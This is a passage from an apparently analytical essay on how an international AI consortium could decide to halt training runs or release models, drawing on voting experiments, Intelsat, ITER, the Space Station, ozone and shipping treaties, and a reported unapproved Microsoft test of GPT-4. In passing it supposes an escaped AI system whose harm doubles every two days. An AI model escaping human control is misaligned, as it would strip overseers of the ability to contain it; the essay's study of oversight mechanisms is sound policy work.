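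If *Racing to the precipice* is right about the effects of information, though, inspectors should reveal fairly little. Confirming that a company's machines are idle makes it safer for its rivals to stop, but also revealing how good its unfinished model is may give them a reason to hurry when the halt ends. A company outside the agreement is a harder problem, because if members promise to stop only when every company does, that one company can keep all the others running.

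### One institution or several

Someone has to hold the promises, check the machines and decide whether a test has reached the agreed score. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, used the history of other international regimes to weigh a central institution for AI against a collection of separate ones. One worry is that a central institution may be slow and brittle. It may be slow because, as in Scharpf's trap, a single council that needs unanimity can keep an outdated limit in force for everybody. It may be brittle because a deadlock, or a mistake in choosing the test, affects all the members at once. With three separate regulators, one might still act when the other two were stuck.

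But separate institutions also take time to coordinate. Five companies that made agreements in pairs would need ten agreements, each with its own trigger and inspectors, and a company could break one without breaking the rest. Such agreements work poorly for a common halt, because each company's willingness to stop depends on what all the others do.

Centralisation also comes in degrees. Cihon and colleagues note that trade is highly but not entirely centralised under the World Trade Organization. For AI, they recommended monitoring, for the time being, whether existing efforts were organising themselves or falling short. That was sensible advice in 2020, but an emergency halt leaves less time for monitoring. A consortium could centralise only the trigger for a common halt and leave national regulators free to stop their own companies earlier. If the consortium then deadlocked, the common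 halt would be delayed, but a worried government could still act at home.

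## Measured effects of voting rules in experiments and international organisations

The three-day decision time for each member in the earlier example was an assumption. Experimenters have measured delay by paying people to reach agreement under different voting rules, and political scientists have timed decisions in real organisations.

### Bargaining over £20

Miller and Vanberg (2013), in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, tested Buchanan and Tullock's idea that people hold out for more when a decision needs everyone's consent. In their experiment, 48 Oxford students bargained in groups of three over how to divide £20. Each member proposed a division, all three voted on every proposal, and a computer picked one proposal at random. If that proposal had enough votes, the game ended. Otherwise, the sum shrank by 10% and the group tried again. Half the students played under majority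 rule, which required two votes, and half under unanimity. Each student played 15 paid games with changing partners.

In the first round, 87% of proposals passed under majority rule and 70% under unanimity. If later rounds had the same pass rates, a group would need an average of 1.15 rounds and lose about 1.5% of the money under majority rule, compared with 1.43 rounds and about 4.1% under unanimity. This gap is much smaller than in the waiting-time example, where five consents took almost three times as long as three. But the students couldn't put off answering, so the experiment measured only the delay caused by refusals, whereas a government can also cause delay by not responding.

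Part of the gap arises because three people are less likely to agree than two. To find out whether the rule also changed behaviour, Miller and Vanberg compared how students responded to similar offers. In theory, a student who refuses an offer can expect to get about 30% of the money. Students refused offers at that level 64% of the time under unanimity and 48% of the time under majority rule. Above 31%, the rule made no difference, and students accepted about 90% of the time.

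The likely reason is that refusing is riskier under majority rule, because the other two members can make a deal without you. Over the last ten games, 78% of majority-rule proposals gave one member nothing, while almost every proposal under unanimity gave each member at least 30%. So the veto did protect members, as Buchanan and Tullock expected.

Holding out didn't gain the students much, though. In 22 cases, a student under unanimity refused an offer and the group went on to a second round. The refused offers averaged 28% of the money, and the next offers averaged 32%. But each refusal cost the group £2, a tenth of the money, so 32% of what remained was worth only 28.8% of the original sum.

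The experiment had only 48 students, and the difference in passage rates is barely statistically significant. Miller and Vanberg note that their test treats repeated decisions by the same people as independent, which may overstate the significance. The students also couldn't talk to each other.

In an earlier experiment that Miller and Vanberg review, Fréchette and colleagues found that first proposals failed more often when the sum being divided did not shrink between rounds. People are in less of a hurry when waiting costs them nothing. This suggests that stopping a training run by default would give every consortium member a reason to settle, because idle chips cost them all money. If the run continues by default, a member that profits from it may feel no pressure to settle, even while the danger to the others grows.

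In another experiment, Kagel and colleagues gave one member of each three-person group a veto. That member got a larger share, and the groups took longer to agree. A consortium can therefore have some of the problems of a unanimity rule even if only one member can block a decision, as the US could under Forethought's plan.

Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, found that larger groups were slower to agree under both majority rule and unanimity, with proposals failing more often. Unanimity was slower than majority rule at both group sizes, but to their surprise the extra delay was no greater in large groups. Buchanan and Tullock had expected unanimity to become especially difficult as a group grew. On this evidence, a consortium of nine would be slower than one of five under either rule, and keeping the membership small would speed up decisions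 even if the voting threshold never changed.

Quick agreement isn't always good. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* considers bargaining over a sum that may grow if the group waits. The group can err by settling when it should have waited, or by waiting when there is nothing to gain. Earlier theory predicts that majority rule leads groups to settle too early, because a majority may take what is available now and leave the other members with nothing. Consortium members that expect to profit from an early release of weights might likewise vote for it, even if six more months of testing would be worth more to the whole consortium.

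### Judging evidence together

In jury experiments, the group's decision can be right or wrong, whereas in bargaining experiments people only have to accept a division. Each person in a jury experiment sees private evidence, such as a ball drawn from one of two hidden jars, and the group votes on which jar the balls came from.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted that unanimity could lead juries to convict more innocent people. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* found that laboratory juries instead convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule.

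The study explains this with quantal response equilibrium, a model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes. Under unanimity, one mistaken vote to acquit prevents a conviction, whereas under majority rule the other jurors can outvote it. Such mistakes therefore make a unanimous jury less likely to convict, which can outweigh the effect of the strategic voting that the theory predicted.

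This changes the earlier result for the five-member consortium, where strategic voting let a dangerous model through in 5% of cases under unanimity, compared with 0.86% under majority voting. If members who saw a warning sign approved only 30% of the time, rather than about half, the figure for unanimity would fall to 0.7%, slightly below the figure for majority voting, though unanimity would still block 30% of safe releases. The two rules would let through dangerous models equally often if these members approved about 32% of the time. Whether unanimity is the safer rule for a release depends on how often members ignore their own evidence, which can't be determined from theory alone.

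The same inconsistency in voting is harmful when the group needs unanimity to stop something. Suppose five members have good evidence of a danger, but each has an independent 5% chance of voting the wrong way, perhaps because a minister misreads the briefing. The vote to halt then fails 23% of the time if it must be unanimous, and about 0.1% of the time if it needs only a majority.

Discussion before a vote can matter more than the voting rule. In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, Goeree and Yariv (2011) had groups decide by simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity. Members wanted the same outcome in some groups and had conflicting interests in others. Without discussion, the three rules led to clearly different decisions, much as theory predicted. When members could talk first, the differences shrank and decisions improved under every rule.

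This suggests that a five-member consortium may benefit less from arguing over whether a release should need three votes or four than from ensuring that all members see the same test results. However, governments may be less willing than students to share what they know.

In *Legislative bargaining with costly communication*, each second of discussion raised the chance that the game would end before anyone could make a proposal, leaving the players with fixed payments that added up to less than the sum they were bargaining over. They still talked for longer under unanimity than under majority rule. This setup is closer to an emergency than most bargaining experiments, because the players can't know how long they can safely talk. The result suggests that the risk of a disaster doesn't by itself stop people from using up time when everyone must agree.

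A consortium could get much of the benefit of discussion without the delay by sharing test results continuously during a run. When an alarm came, members would already have the evidence and would only need to decide how to respond.

### Avoiding a catastrophe when nobody knows where it starts

Members of a consortium might all agree that training beyond some point is dangerous without knowing where that point is. Climate negotiators face the same uncertainty about rising temperatures, and economists have modelled it as a game.

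In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every member received €0.05 for each chip the group bought, but lost €15 if the group bought fewer than 150. Before buying, each student proposed a group target and pledged an individual contribution, neither of which was binding.

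When the students knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight groups out of ten reached it. When they knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten did. In a third version, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and a computerised spinning wheel chose it after the students had bought their chips. Every group failed in this version and in a fourth, where both the threshold and the loss were uncertain.

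The students understood the danger. When the threshold was uncertain, they proposed higher targets than when they knew it, averaging 166 chips, and pledged almost 16 chips each, but then bought fewer than 8 each. About four in five bought less than they had pledged, while 98% kept their pledges when they knew the threshold.

The payoffs explain why. If the threshold is 150 and everyone else buys 15 chips, a student who also buys 15 pays €6 to avoid a €15 loss that buying fewer would cause. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the €0.05 that every chip pays, so nobody has a selfish reason to buy an expensive chip for €1. But the chip is worth €0.20 to each of ten people, or €2 in total, so the group loses if nobody buys it.

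Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then tried narrower ranges. Their theory predicted a dividing line, with cooperation succeeding if the uncertainty was small enough and failing otherwise. On the game's payoffs, a dear chip is worth its price to the buyer only if the range is less than about 16 chips wide. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, summarise the results, with ten groups for each range:

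| Where the threshold could lie | Value to the buyer of one more €1 chip within that range | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 for the chip that reaches 150 | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 |

Nobody knows anywhere near this precisely at what scale AI training becomes dangerous. The thousandfold gap between the training limits that Hausenloy and colleagues and Forethought propose partly reflects this uncertainty. If these experiments are any guide, fear of the danger will not be enough to make members keep to either limit.

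However, the students could only make promises, not vote on a binding target. If everyone had bought all 20 chips, each would have spent €11 and received €10, a net cost of €1, with no risk of catastrophe. Buying nothing would have cost each €15. A binding proposal that everyone buy 20 should therefore pass even under unanimity. The groups failed because members could break their promises, and a stricter or looser voting rule would not have fixed that.

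A penalty could remove the temptation to buy fewer chips. If the other nine students buy 20 chips each, a student who skips the ten expensive ones saves €10. The student also gives up €0.50 in payments and adds ten percentage points to the chance of losing €15, an expected loss of €1.50. The net gain is €8, so a fine slightly above that would be enough. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend something similar for climate treaties, citing the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricts trade with countries that stay out. The threat in Forethought's proposal to cut off AI-related trade would work the same way, if the members were willing to carry it out.

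Real consortium members also differ in ways the students didn't. A country that leads the field gives up much more by accepting a low limit than a country with few chips does. The binding vote that should pass easily among ten identical players might not pass among five unequal governments, each of which could use a veto to ask for compensation.

### Warnings that arrive halfway

Members would learn more during an actual training run. Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether a late warning can rescue a group that started out badly informed. They put 240 people from the University of Western Australia into groups of six. Each player had $40 and could pay $0, $2 or $4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account ended below a threshold, everyone in the group lost 90% of their remaining money.

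Some groups knew from the start that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. In the sixth round, some of these uncertain groups unexpectedly learned that the range had narrowed, either to between $84 and $156 or to between $108 and $132. The players could also make new proposals and pledges at that point.

Only the narrower warning got the groups to cooperate, and it lowered the risk of catastrophe, though not reliably. OpenAI's first warning about Astra was more like the wider one, and the firm finding that followed was more like the narrower one, so a consortium might well have cooperated only after the firm finding.

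Members would therefore benefit from deciding beforehand how to respond to an ambiguous result. They could also set interim targets. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Milinski and colleagues in which groups were modestly more likely to reach the final threshold if they first had to reach an intermediate one by the middle of the game. A consortium could require members to finish certain safety work before a training run passes its halfway point. But the players in that experiment knew exactly where both thresholds were.

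In the research that Hurlstone and colleagues review, groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when damage builds up gradually. Telling members that a threshold exists makes them more careful, but still not careful enough.

### The record of international organisations

Students bargaining for €15 or £20 may not behave like governments. The alternative is to study real organisations, where the stakes are realistic but the voting rules are not randomly assigned.

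The EU is the most studied case because it has passed thousands of laws under different voting rules. Jonathan Golub and other political scientists have measured how long European Commission proposals take to be adopted. Consistent with the laboratory results, they generally find that laws pass sooner when ministers can decide by qualified majority, the EU's form of supermajority, than when they need unanimity.

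However, unanimity is often required for the issues that are hardest to agree on. EU governments kept their vetoes over matters such as tax, where they would probably have argued for a long time under any rule. Suppose that easy laws take 12 months to pass and hard ones take 36, whatever the voting rule. If 80% of the laws that need unanimity are hard, compared with 20% of the others, laws that need unanimity will take 31 months on average and the others 17. Unanimity would appear to nearly double the time needed, even though the voting rule had no effect.

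Measured delays can also understate the effect of vetoes, because officials may not propose a law that they expect someone to veto, and a law that nobody proposes doesn't show up as a delay. The effect of enlargement is also hard to isolate because the EU has often changed its rules at about the time it admitted new members. Spain and Portugal joined in 1986, for example, and a treaty that greatly extended majority voting took effect the following year.

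Sommerer, Squatrito, Tallberg and Lundgren (2022) compared 30 international organisations from 1980 to 2011 and found that the number of decisions they made each year grew faster in those that relied more on majority voting. But an organisation can make many decisions and still react slowly to a crisis. Governments that already trust each other may also be more willing both to accept majority voting and to make many decisions together. Blake and Payton have studied how states choose voting rules, which a researcher would need to understand to separate a rule's effect from the reasons for choosing it.

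Heidi Hardt's book *Time to React* examines how quickly international organisations respond to crises, and finds that informal ties between ambassadors help to explain why some are faster than others. Ambassadors who know each other well can settle an objection over the phone before the formal meeting. This fits with Goeree and Yariv's finding that discussion can matter more than the voting rule. Selection may also explain part of the link between informal ties and speed, since ambassadors from governments that get along are more likely to become friends.

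Hardt's finding supports keeping a consortium's senior representatives permanently in the same building, with authority to act. This would cost little and help under any voting rule.

### Rehearsing an AI emergency

A decision about a dangerous training run might have to be made within hours by people who disagree about what a test means. EU laws take months or years to pass, and even a peace operation gives governments more time than they might have to contain an escaped AI system. A round of a laboratory game takes minutes, but the players have no technical evidence to argue about and don't have to reach ministers at short notice. Role-playing games can at least recreate the conditions of such a decision.

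The best-known role-playing game about AI is *Intelligence Rising*, in which participants play governments and AI companies as the technology advances. In 2024 its organisers reported that, in 43 games over four years, players often negotiated international agreements, and that these often came under strain, sometimes because of an unexpected crisis.

Such games are good for finding gaps in a plan. If five players spend twenty minutes working out who is allowed to call a vote, the drafters should fix that clause. The games are much less useful for estimating how often something would happen in reality, because the players know that nobody will be hurt, the organisers decide what each move leads to, and experts who chose to spend a day on AI policy may be more cooperative than five cabinets.

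A game could still measure the effect of a voting rule if the organisers ran the same crisis many times and assigned the rules at random. In the earlier calculations, a real danger led to a halt 84% of the time when three of five members had to agree and 53% when four did. A good chance of detecting a difference that large would require about 32 groups under each rule, or 64 games with 320 players. That is about one and a half times as many games as *Intelligence Rising* had run in its first four years. Detecting a smaller difference would require more games.

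## How earlier joint projects and treaties handled urgent decisions

Earlier international projects and treaties had different ways of handling urgent decisions when members couldn't agree in time. Intelsat, the satellite organisation, needed fewer votes to make a decision after sixty days of disagreement. On the International Space Station, one partner can decide if consensus fails, and the commander has emergency powers. Some environmental and shipping treaties let members tighten the rules without ratifying them again. The fusion project ITER kept unanimity for its most important decisions and tried to speed up by changing its management.

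### Sixty days to agree on a satellite

In the early 1960s the US was behind the Soviet Union in space but ahead in communications satellites, and it wanted a global network quickly. William Gilbert Carter worked on the plan at the State Department. In the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with William Gilbert Carter* (1985), he recalled that some colleagues favoured a body like the UN, with one vote per country. His own bureau expected such a body to debate for years without agreeing on anything.

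The founders chose weighted voting instead. Their 1964 treaty, reprinted in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave each member votes in proportion to its share of the costs. The US had 61%, which it held through COMSAT, a private company that Congress had set up for the purpose. (Forethought gives the US share as 60.1%, but the treaty's annex lists 61.0.)

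Most decisions needed only a majority of the votes cast, so the US, with 61 points, could make them alone. For fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts and launches, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5 points, which meant a total of 73.5. If the members had not decided within sixty days, the margin for some of these matters fell to 8.5 points and the required total to 69.5.

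| Members in favour | Votes | Enough before day 60? | Enough after day 60? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US alone | 61.0 | No | No |
| US and UK | 69.4 | No | No |
| US, Canada, Australia and Japan | 69.5 | No | Yes |
| US, France and West Germany | 73.2 | No | Yes |
| US, UK and France | 75.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone except the US | 39.0 | No | No |

The Europeans together held 30.5% of the votes. If they stayed united, they could block a decision for sixty days, because the US could find only 8.5 points elsewhere. After that, Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly enough votes to let the US go ahead, so the Europeans could still block the decision if any one of those three sided with them. Refusing to attend wouldn't have helped the Europeans, since a quorum needed only the US and another 8.5 points.

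The US kept its veto throughout. Richard Colino, who worked on COMSAT's dealings with the other members, called it an "absolute veto on all decisions" in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Richard Colino* (1985). The deadline therefore stopped the smaller members from blocking decisions by delaying them, but the US, the largest member, could still block them.

COMSAT could also usually choose when the sixty days began, since they ran from the date when someone proposed a matter for decision. Besides casting the American votes, COMSAT managed the network, so it recommended which satellites to build and submitted contracts worth more than $500,000 for approval. In an AI consortium, the company that develops the model might likewise choose when to propose the next training run. A member with doubts would then have to gather evidence by a deadline that someone else had set.

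The founders limited the clause to their first network. It covered the choice of satellite for basic global coverage, which they hoped to achieve in late 1967, and the budgets, contracts and launches for that satellite and an earlier experimental one. It didn't cover later improvements to the network, charges to users or changes to the rules. After Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969, few decisions still fell under the clause.

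The balance of votes also changed as members joined. New members could receive up to 17% of the votes, which reduced everyone else's share. Once the first newcomer joined, Canada, Australia and Japan fell just below 8.5 points and could no longer give the US its majority by themselves. But when newcomers from outside Europe held about 4.4%, they and those three countries together had 12.5 points, enough for the US to outvote a united Europe on the first day. A consortium that copied such a rule would need to recalculate who can block a decision each time a member joins.

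Forethought reports that Intelsat made most of its decisions unanimously. It is unclear whether anyone ever used the sixty-day clause. The Europeans may have settled early because they knew they could lose the vote two months later, or the members may have had little to argue about.

### Delay outside the committee

Some of the early decisions didn't go through the committee. COMSAT had ordered the first satellite, Early Bird, before the treaty existed, and the treaty kept existing contracts in force as continuing obligations. Colino recalled that American regulators had consulted several companies, and all of them advised against the high orbit Early Bird would use. The regulators let COMSAT try it anyway as an experiment, and it worked.

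The largest member could also cause delays. According to Colino, COMSAT's board nearly refused to approve the agreement in June 1964, after the negotiators had initialled it. The government sent National Guard planes to bring in enough board members for a quorum, and the chairman, Leo Welch, threatened that he and the company's president would resign unless the board approved it. Colino wasn't in the room and told the story two decades later, so the details may be unreliable. Still, a consortium of AI companies would have the same difficulty if its representatives could vote only after their own boards had met.

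The treaty estimated the cost of the network at $200 million. If the committee asked for more, a member could decline to pay without delaying the others, who could cover its share and take over the corresponding votes. Above $300 million, all the members had to hold a conference before the committee decided. If an AI consortium added this rule to Belfield's staged funding, a member that refused to pay for a larger training run would lose influence over the run just when it had become worried about it.

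### An interim agreement that outlasted its deadline

The Europeans accepted American dominance because the 1964 treaty was temporary. They expected their technology to improve and wanted to renegotiate from a stronger position. The treaty set 1 January 1970 as the target for a permanent agreement, but it kept the interim rules in force until permanent ones replaced them. The US could therefore keep its majority as long as the talks went on.

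The talks began in February 1969. Abbott Washburn, an American negotiator, told the COMSAT History Project that the central issue was how to internationalise an organisation that had been "very much a creature of the United States". Japan and Australia put together a compromise in 1970, and the members agreed on a text in May 1971. It took effect in February 1973, three years after the target date.

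The US had offered to give up some of its power from the start. Its October 1967 proposal, reprinted in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*, would have capped any member's vote at 50% and required two thirds of the votes for every substantive decision. A member at the cap would have needed another 16.7 percentage points of the vote from other members, compared with 12.5 under the interim rules.

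The final agreement went further, capping the American vote at 40% and moving management of the network from COMSAT to Intelsat itself over a transition that lasted until 1979. The new Board of Governors could make a substantive decision with the support of at least four governors holding two thirds of the voting power, which the US could block alone while it held more than a third. The board could also make one with the support of all but three governors, regardless of their voting power. To block a decision entirely, the US therefore needed three other governors on its side.

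This was a much better deal for the smaller members, but they got it after the most important technical choices had been made. Forethought argues that the US knowingly traded long-term influence for control over the early decisions. That order would be dangerous in an AI consortium, because if the first model could do most of the work of building the second, a fair vote eight years later might come too late to matter. A consortium that begins with interim rules should set a date for them to expire, and stop training on that date if its members have not agreed on new ones.

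### ITER: unanimity and a slow project

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its members are the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the US. The EU pays five elevenths of the construction cost and the others one eleventh each, so a vote weighted by contributions gives the EU about 45% and each of the others about 9%.

Voting weights don't affect decisions that require unanimity. According to Forethought, these include the budget, the choice of Director-General, changes to cost sharing, new members and amendments. On these subjects, a member that pays 9% of the costs can block one that pays 45%. Members also had to adopt the weighted voting system unanimously.

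A weighted vote also couldn't make the members deliver parts on time. Each member contributes mostly equipment rather than money, and orders that equipment through its own agency. To change a component's design, the central team had to persuade the agency responsible, which had its own budget and answered to its own government.

The ITER agreement calls for an independent assessment of the project's management every two years. The 2013 assessment, led by the American research manager William Madia, sharply criticised slow and poorly defined decision-making, a lack of urgency, and conflicts between the central team and the members' agencies. It recommended having fewer senior managers and replacing the Director-General sooner than planned. Most of these criticisms concerned the project's day-to-day management, and the members could respond to them without changing the treaty.

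In March 2015 the members appointed Bernard Bigot as Director-General and approved his plan for reform. He brought the heads of the members' agencies onto a joint executive board with the central team. The members also gave him more authority over technical decisions and a reserve fund for design changes, so these no longer had to wait for the members to settle who would pay. The members still had to approve the budget unanimously.

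It is hard to tell how much this helped. In 2016 ITER rescheduled the reactor's first plasma for 2025, but in 2024 it moved the start of research operations to 2034. Defective components and the pandemic caused part of that delay, and no voting rule would have prevented either. ITER is therefore weaker evidence against unanimity than its reputation suggests, though it does show that a joint project can be slow even after its members agree on what to do.

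ITER also has something close to a halt right, held by a regulator rather than a member's representative. The project must follow French nuclear safety law. In January 2022 the French nuclear safety authority refused to let the team start welding the reactor's vacuum vessel together, which would have been very hard to undo, until the team had resolved several safety questions. The regulator didn't need a vote of the members, and welding couldn't start without its approval. The country that hosts an AI consortium's data centres could give its regulator the same power over steps such as releasing weights. That would protect the other members only if the regulator were independent of the host government, and its independence would matter most if that government also led the project.

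### The Space Station: a tie-breaker and a commander

Fifteen governments signed the current Space Station agreement in January 1998, and five space agencies carry it out. The agreement makes consensus the goal in the station's management bodies and leaves the procedure for deadlocks to separate memoranda between NASA and the other agencies. Under the memoranda, a coordination board tries to decide by consensus, but its NASA chair may decide if the board can't agree in the time available. The board's decisions are not supposed to take away rights that the memoranda specifically give to a partner.

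Unlike Intelsat's rule, this one has no fixed waiting period. If a decision must be made by tomorrow, the partners have until tomorrow to reach consensus. That makes the procedure fast, but it also lets NASA influence the outcome by deciding how urgent a matter is. The other partners don't have to agree with the decision, although in practice some of them have to carry it out.

The International Space Station has relied mostly on Russian engines to stay in orbit, so NASA, as chair, couldn't simply overrule Russia and run the station alone. Russia announced in 2022 that it would leave the project after 2024, then agreed the following year to stay until 2028. In an AI consortium, chip-making countries might have similar protection from being overruled, but a partner that supplied only money might not.

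A space station crew with a fire or an air leak can't wait for a board to decide what to do. The International Space Station's code of conduct, which the partners approved in 2000, gives the commander authority to use any reasonable and necessary means to protect the crew and the station. The commander normally works under the direction of a flight director on the ground. Both follow flight rules, which set out decisions in advance so that nobody has to debate them during an emergency.

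On 15 November 2021, Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, creating more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. Flight controllers woke the seven crew members of the International Space Station and told them to close the hatches between modules and shelter in their docked spacecraft. They stayed there for about two hours while the station passed near the debris. The station's commander, Anton Shkaplerov, was Russian. Russia, a partner in the station, had caused the danger by acting alone, but the crew could respond without waiting for the partners to discuss who was to blame.

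The crew lost two hours of work by sheltering, and the decision committed nobody to anything permanent. It is a good model for the short halts by staff that Hastings-Woodhouse recommends, though engineers would have less incentive to stop than a commander who may die if he or she ignores a leak. An engineer who ignores a bad test result may be rewarded for finishing on schedule.

### Changing a treaty without new signatures

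A normal treaty amendment binds only the countries that ratify it, which often means waiting for their parliaments. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts substances that damage the ozone layer, has a faster procedure for substances that it already controls. It works as follows:

1. The secretariat sends a proposed "adjustment" to the members at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
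2. The members try to reach consensus. If they fail, two thirds of those present and voting can adopt the adjustment, provided that this includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed ones.
3. The adjustment normally takes effect six months after the UN, which holds the treaty, formally notifies the members.

The adjustment then binds every member, including any that voted against it. A country cannot opt out of a single adjustment, so one that refuses to comply would have to leave the treaty, which requires a year's notice.

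In September 2007, members of the Montreal Protocol used its adjustment procedure to speed up the phase-out of HCFCs, a group of chemicals used in refrigerators and air conditioners. Developing countries agreed to freeze their use in 2013 instead of 2016, and to end nearly all of it by 2030 instead of 2040. The adjustment took effect less than eight months later, on 14 May 2008. Controlling HFCs, which the treaty did not yet cover, required an ordinary amendment. The members adopted it in October 2016, and it took effect in January 2019, but the US ratified it only in 2022.

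Members of the Montreal Protocol have adopted its adjustments by consensus, so the rule allowing a two-thirds vote has mattered mainly as a threat. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes, and a fund paid for much of the cost in developing countries. An AI consortium may lack such help. If it tightened a limit on training compute, it would have no obvious substitute to offer a country that had just built data centres.

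The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, deals with slow governments by treating silence as consent. Its main safety treaty used to require two thirds of the members to accept each amendment explicitly. None of the amendments the IMO adopted between 1966 and 1973 got enough acceptances to take effect. Many governments had no objection but never replied.

The 1974 version of the treaty made acceptance the default for amendments to most technical rules. The IMO circulates a proposal at least six months before its safety committee considers it. Two thirds of the members present and voting can adopt it, as long as at least a third of all members are present. They then set a deadline for objections, normally at least a year later. The amendment counts as accepted on that date unless more than a third of the members object, or members with at least half of the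 world's merchant shipping do. It takes effect six months later. A government that objected in time isn't bound by it, though its ships may still have to comply when they enter other countries' ports.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used this procedure for new security rules on ships and ports. A conference adopted the rules on 12 December 2002, and they took effect on 1 July 2004, which was fast for a global treaty but almost three years after the attacks.

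The Montreal Protocol binds a country even if it is outvoted, while the IMO's rules let a country exempt itself if it does so openly and by a deadline. Such exemptions are tolerable for a ship safety rule because a badly equipped ship mostly endangers its own crew. They would defeat the purpose of a limit on AI training, because the country most eager to exceed the limit would be the one to object.

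### From satellites to training runs

These procedures solve different problems, and only the station's emergency powers were designed to work within hours:

| Procedure | Effect of one member's objection | Effect of one member's silence | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat's falling threshold | Less able to block after 60 days | Same as an objection | Up to 60 days |
| Space Station tie-breaker | NASA's chair can decide anyway | Same as an objection | As long as the decision allows |
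| Space Station emergency powers | None until the danger is over | None | Minutes to hours |
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | Can be outvoted and is still bound | None, if others can reach the majority | At least a year, counting notice |
| IMO tacit acceptance | Exempts that member | Counts as consent | Normally two years or more, counting notice |

Whether a procedure suits an AI consortium depends on which decision it makes easier. Intelsat's deadline helped the majority build and launch satellites. A similar deadline for releasing a model would give members who favored release a reason to wait until their opponents could no longer block it. In the earlier five-member example, lowering the requirement from four votes to three after sixty days would raise the chance of a dangerous release from 0.05% to 0.86%, even though the members had learned nothing new.

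The same device makes more sense for halts. Suppose that stopping a run takes three votes on the first day and two after that. If the members' judgements don't change overnight, the chance that a real danger leads to a halt rises from 84% to 97%, while the chance of stopping a harmless run rises from about 0.1% to 2.3%. But the threshold should fall within a day or two. In the case of the escaped model whose harm doubled every two days, a sixty-day wait would allow thirty doublings, and a halt would then come too late to protect anything.

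Treating silence as consent can speed up a halt, as in the earlier example with a two-day deadline. Using the same rule to approve the release of weights would be reckless, because a member could lose its only chance to object while its experts were still reading the test results.

Even the faster treaty procedures would struggle to keep up with AI. A Montreal-style adjustment takes about fourteen months if it follows the 2007 timetable and members receive six months' notice. If algorithms improved threefold each year, as MIRI's draft assumes, developers could by then stay within a fixed training limit and train a model that would have needed 3.6 times as much computing power at the start. The Montreal Protocol's timetable of future cuts suggests a better approach than a single limit. A consortium could likewise schedule its training limit to fall by two thirds every year unless the members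 voted to change it, so that the strictness of the rule would not depend on how fast they could meet.

None of the older projects had to worry much about copying. A country that left Intelsat couldn't take a satellite with it, and for years it would have needed an American rocket to launch its own, so Intelsat could let an outvoted member withdraw on three months' notice without much risk. A member that leaves an AI consortium with the weights has the finished product, so the consortium would need to secure the weights before telling a member that it had lost an important vote.

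Intelsat also kept the most sensitive military technology out of the shared project. Members were entitled to inventions from its contracts, except those concerning rockets, which could also carry nuclear warheads. Armed forces built separate satellites for their secret communications. An AI consortium could not separate its work this way, since the same model might write software for a bank and find weaknesses in an enemy's network. Members would have a stronger reason to cheat, and the leading member a stronger reason to keep control. The consequences of mistakes also differ. Intelsat's members agreed not to hold each other liable if a satellite broke down, which was reasonable for the worst technical failure they had in mind.

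These projects are well known partly because they lasted, so they probably make joint control look easier than it is. The European Launcher Development Organisation, founded in the 1960s to build a rocket, was less successful. Britain built the first stage, France the second and West Germany the third, with no strong central authority. The rocket never put a satellite into orbit, and the European Space Agency replaced the organisation in 1975.

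Other projects failed before they began because governments wouldn't accept the voting rule. In 1946 the US proposed to put nuclear technology under an international authority, and insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union, which would have been outvoted, refused. Intelsat's members accepted a rule that let the other members override a member's opposition after sixty days, but they risked losing only disputes about satellites and contracts.

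## AI partnerships in which release needed joint approval

An unapproved AI release is easier to hide than an unapproved satellite launch, which the other members of Intelsat would have noticed. An AI company can add a new model to an existing product for a small share of its users, and its partners may not find out for some time. Microsoft did this with an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, although the two companies had agreed to review new models together before release.

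### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft have worked together since 2019, and OpenAI developed its models on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. In an account prepared for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Microsoft described a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose review processes the companies had set up in 2021. A model that reached an agreed capability threshold needed a review before its first release or before it went into another product. Staff wrote up how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, and the board considered the results. By late 2023 it had reviewed several models, including GPT-4. Microsoft also ran its own safety review of each product.

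Microsoft's description of the process doesn't name the board's members or give its voting rule. Nothing technical seems to have enforced the review requirement. Microsoft ran both the data centres and Bing, the search engine in which it wanted to use GPT-4.

### The test in India

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, made the missed review public in June 2024. As Roose (2024) reported in the New York Times, Kokotajlo said that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. He had been told that Microsoft hadn't obtained the joint board's approval. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch.

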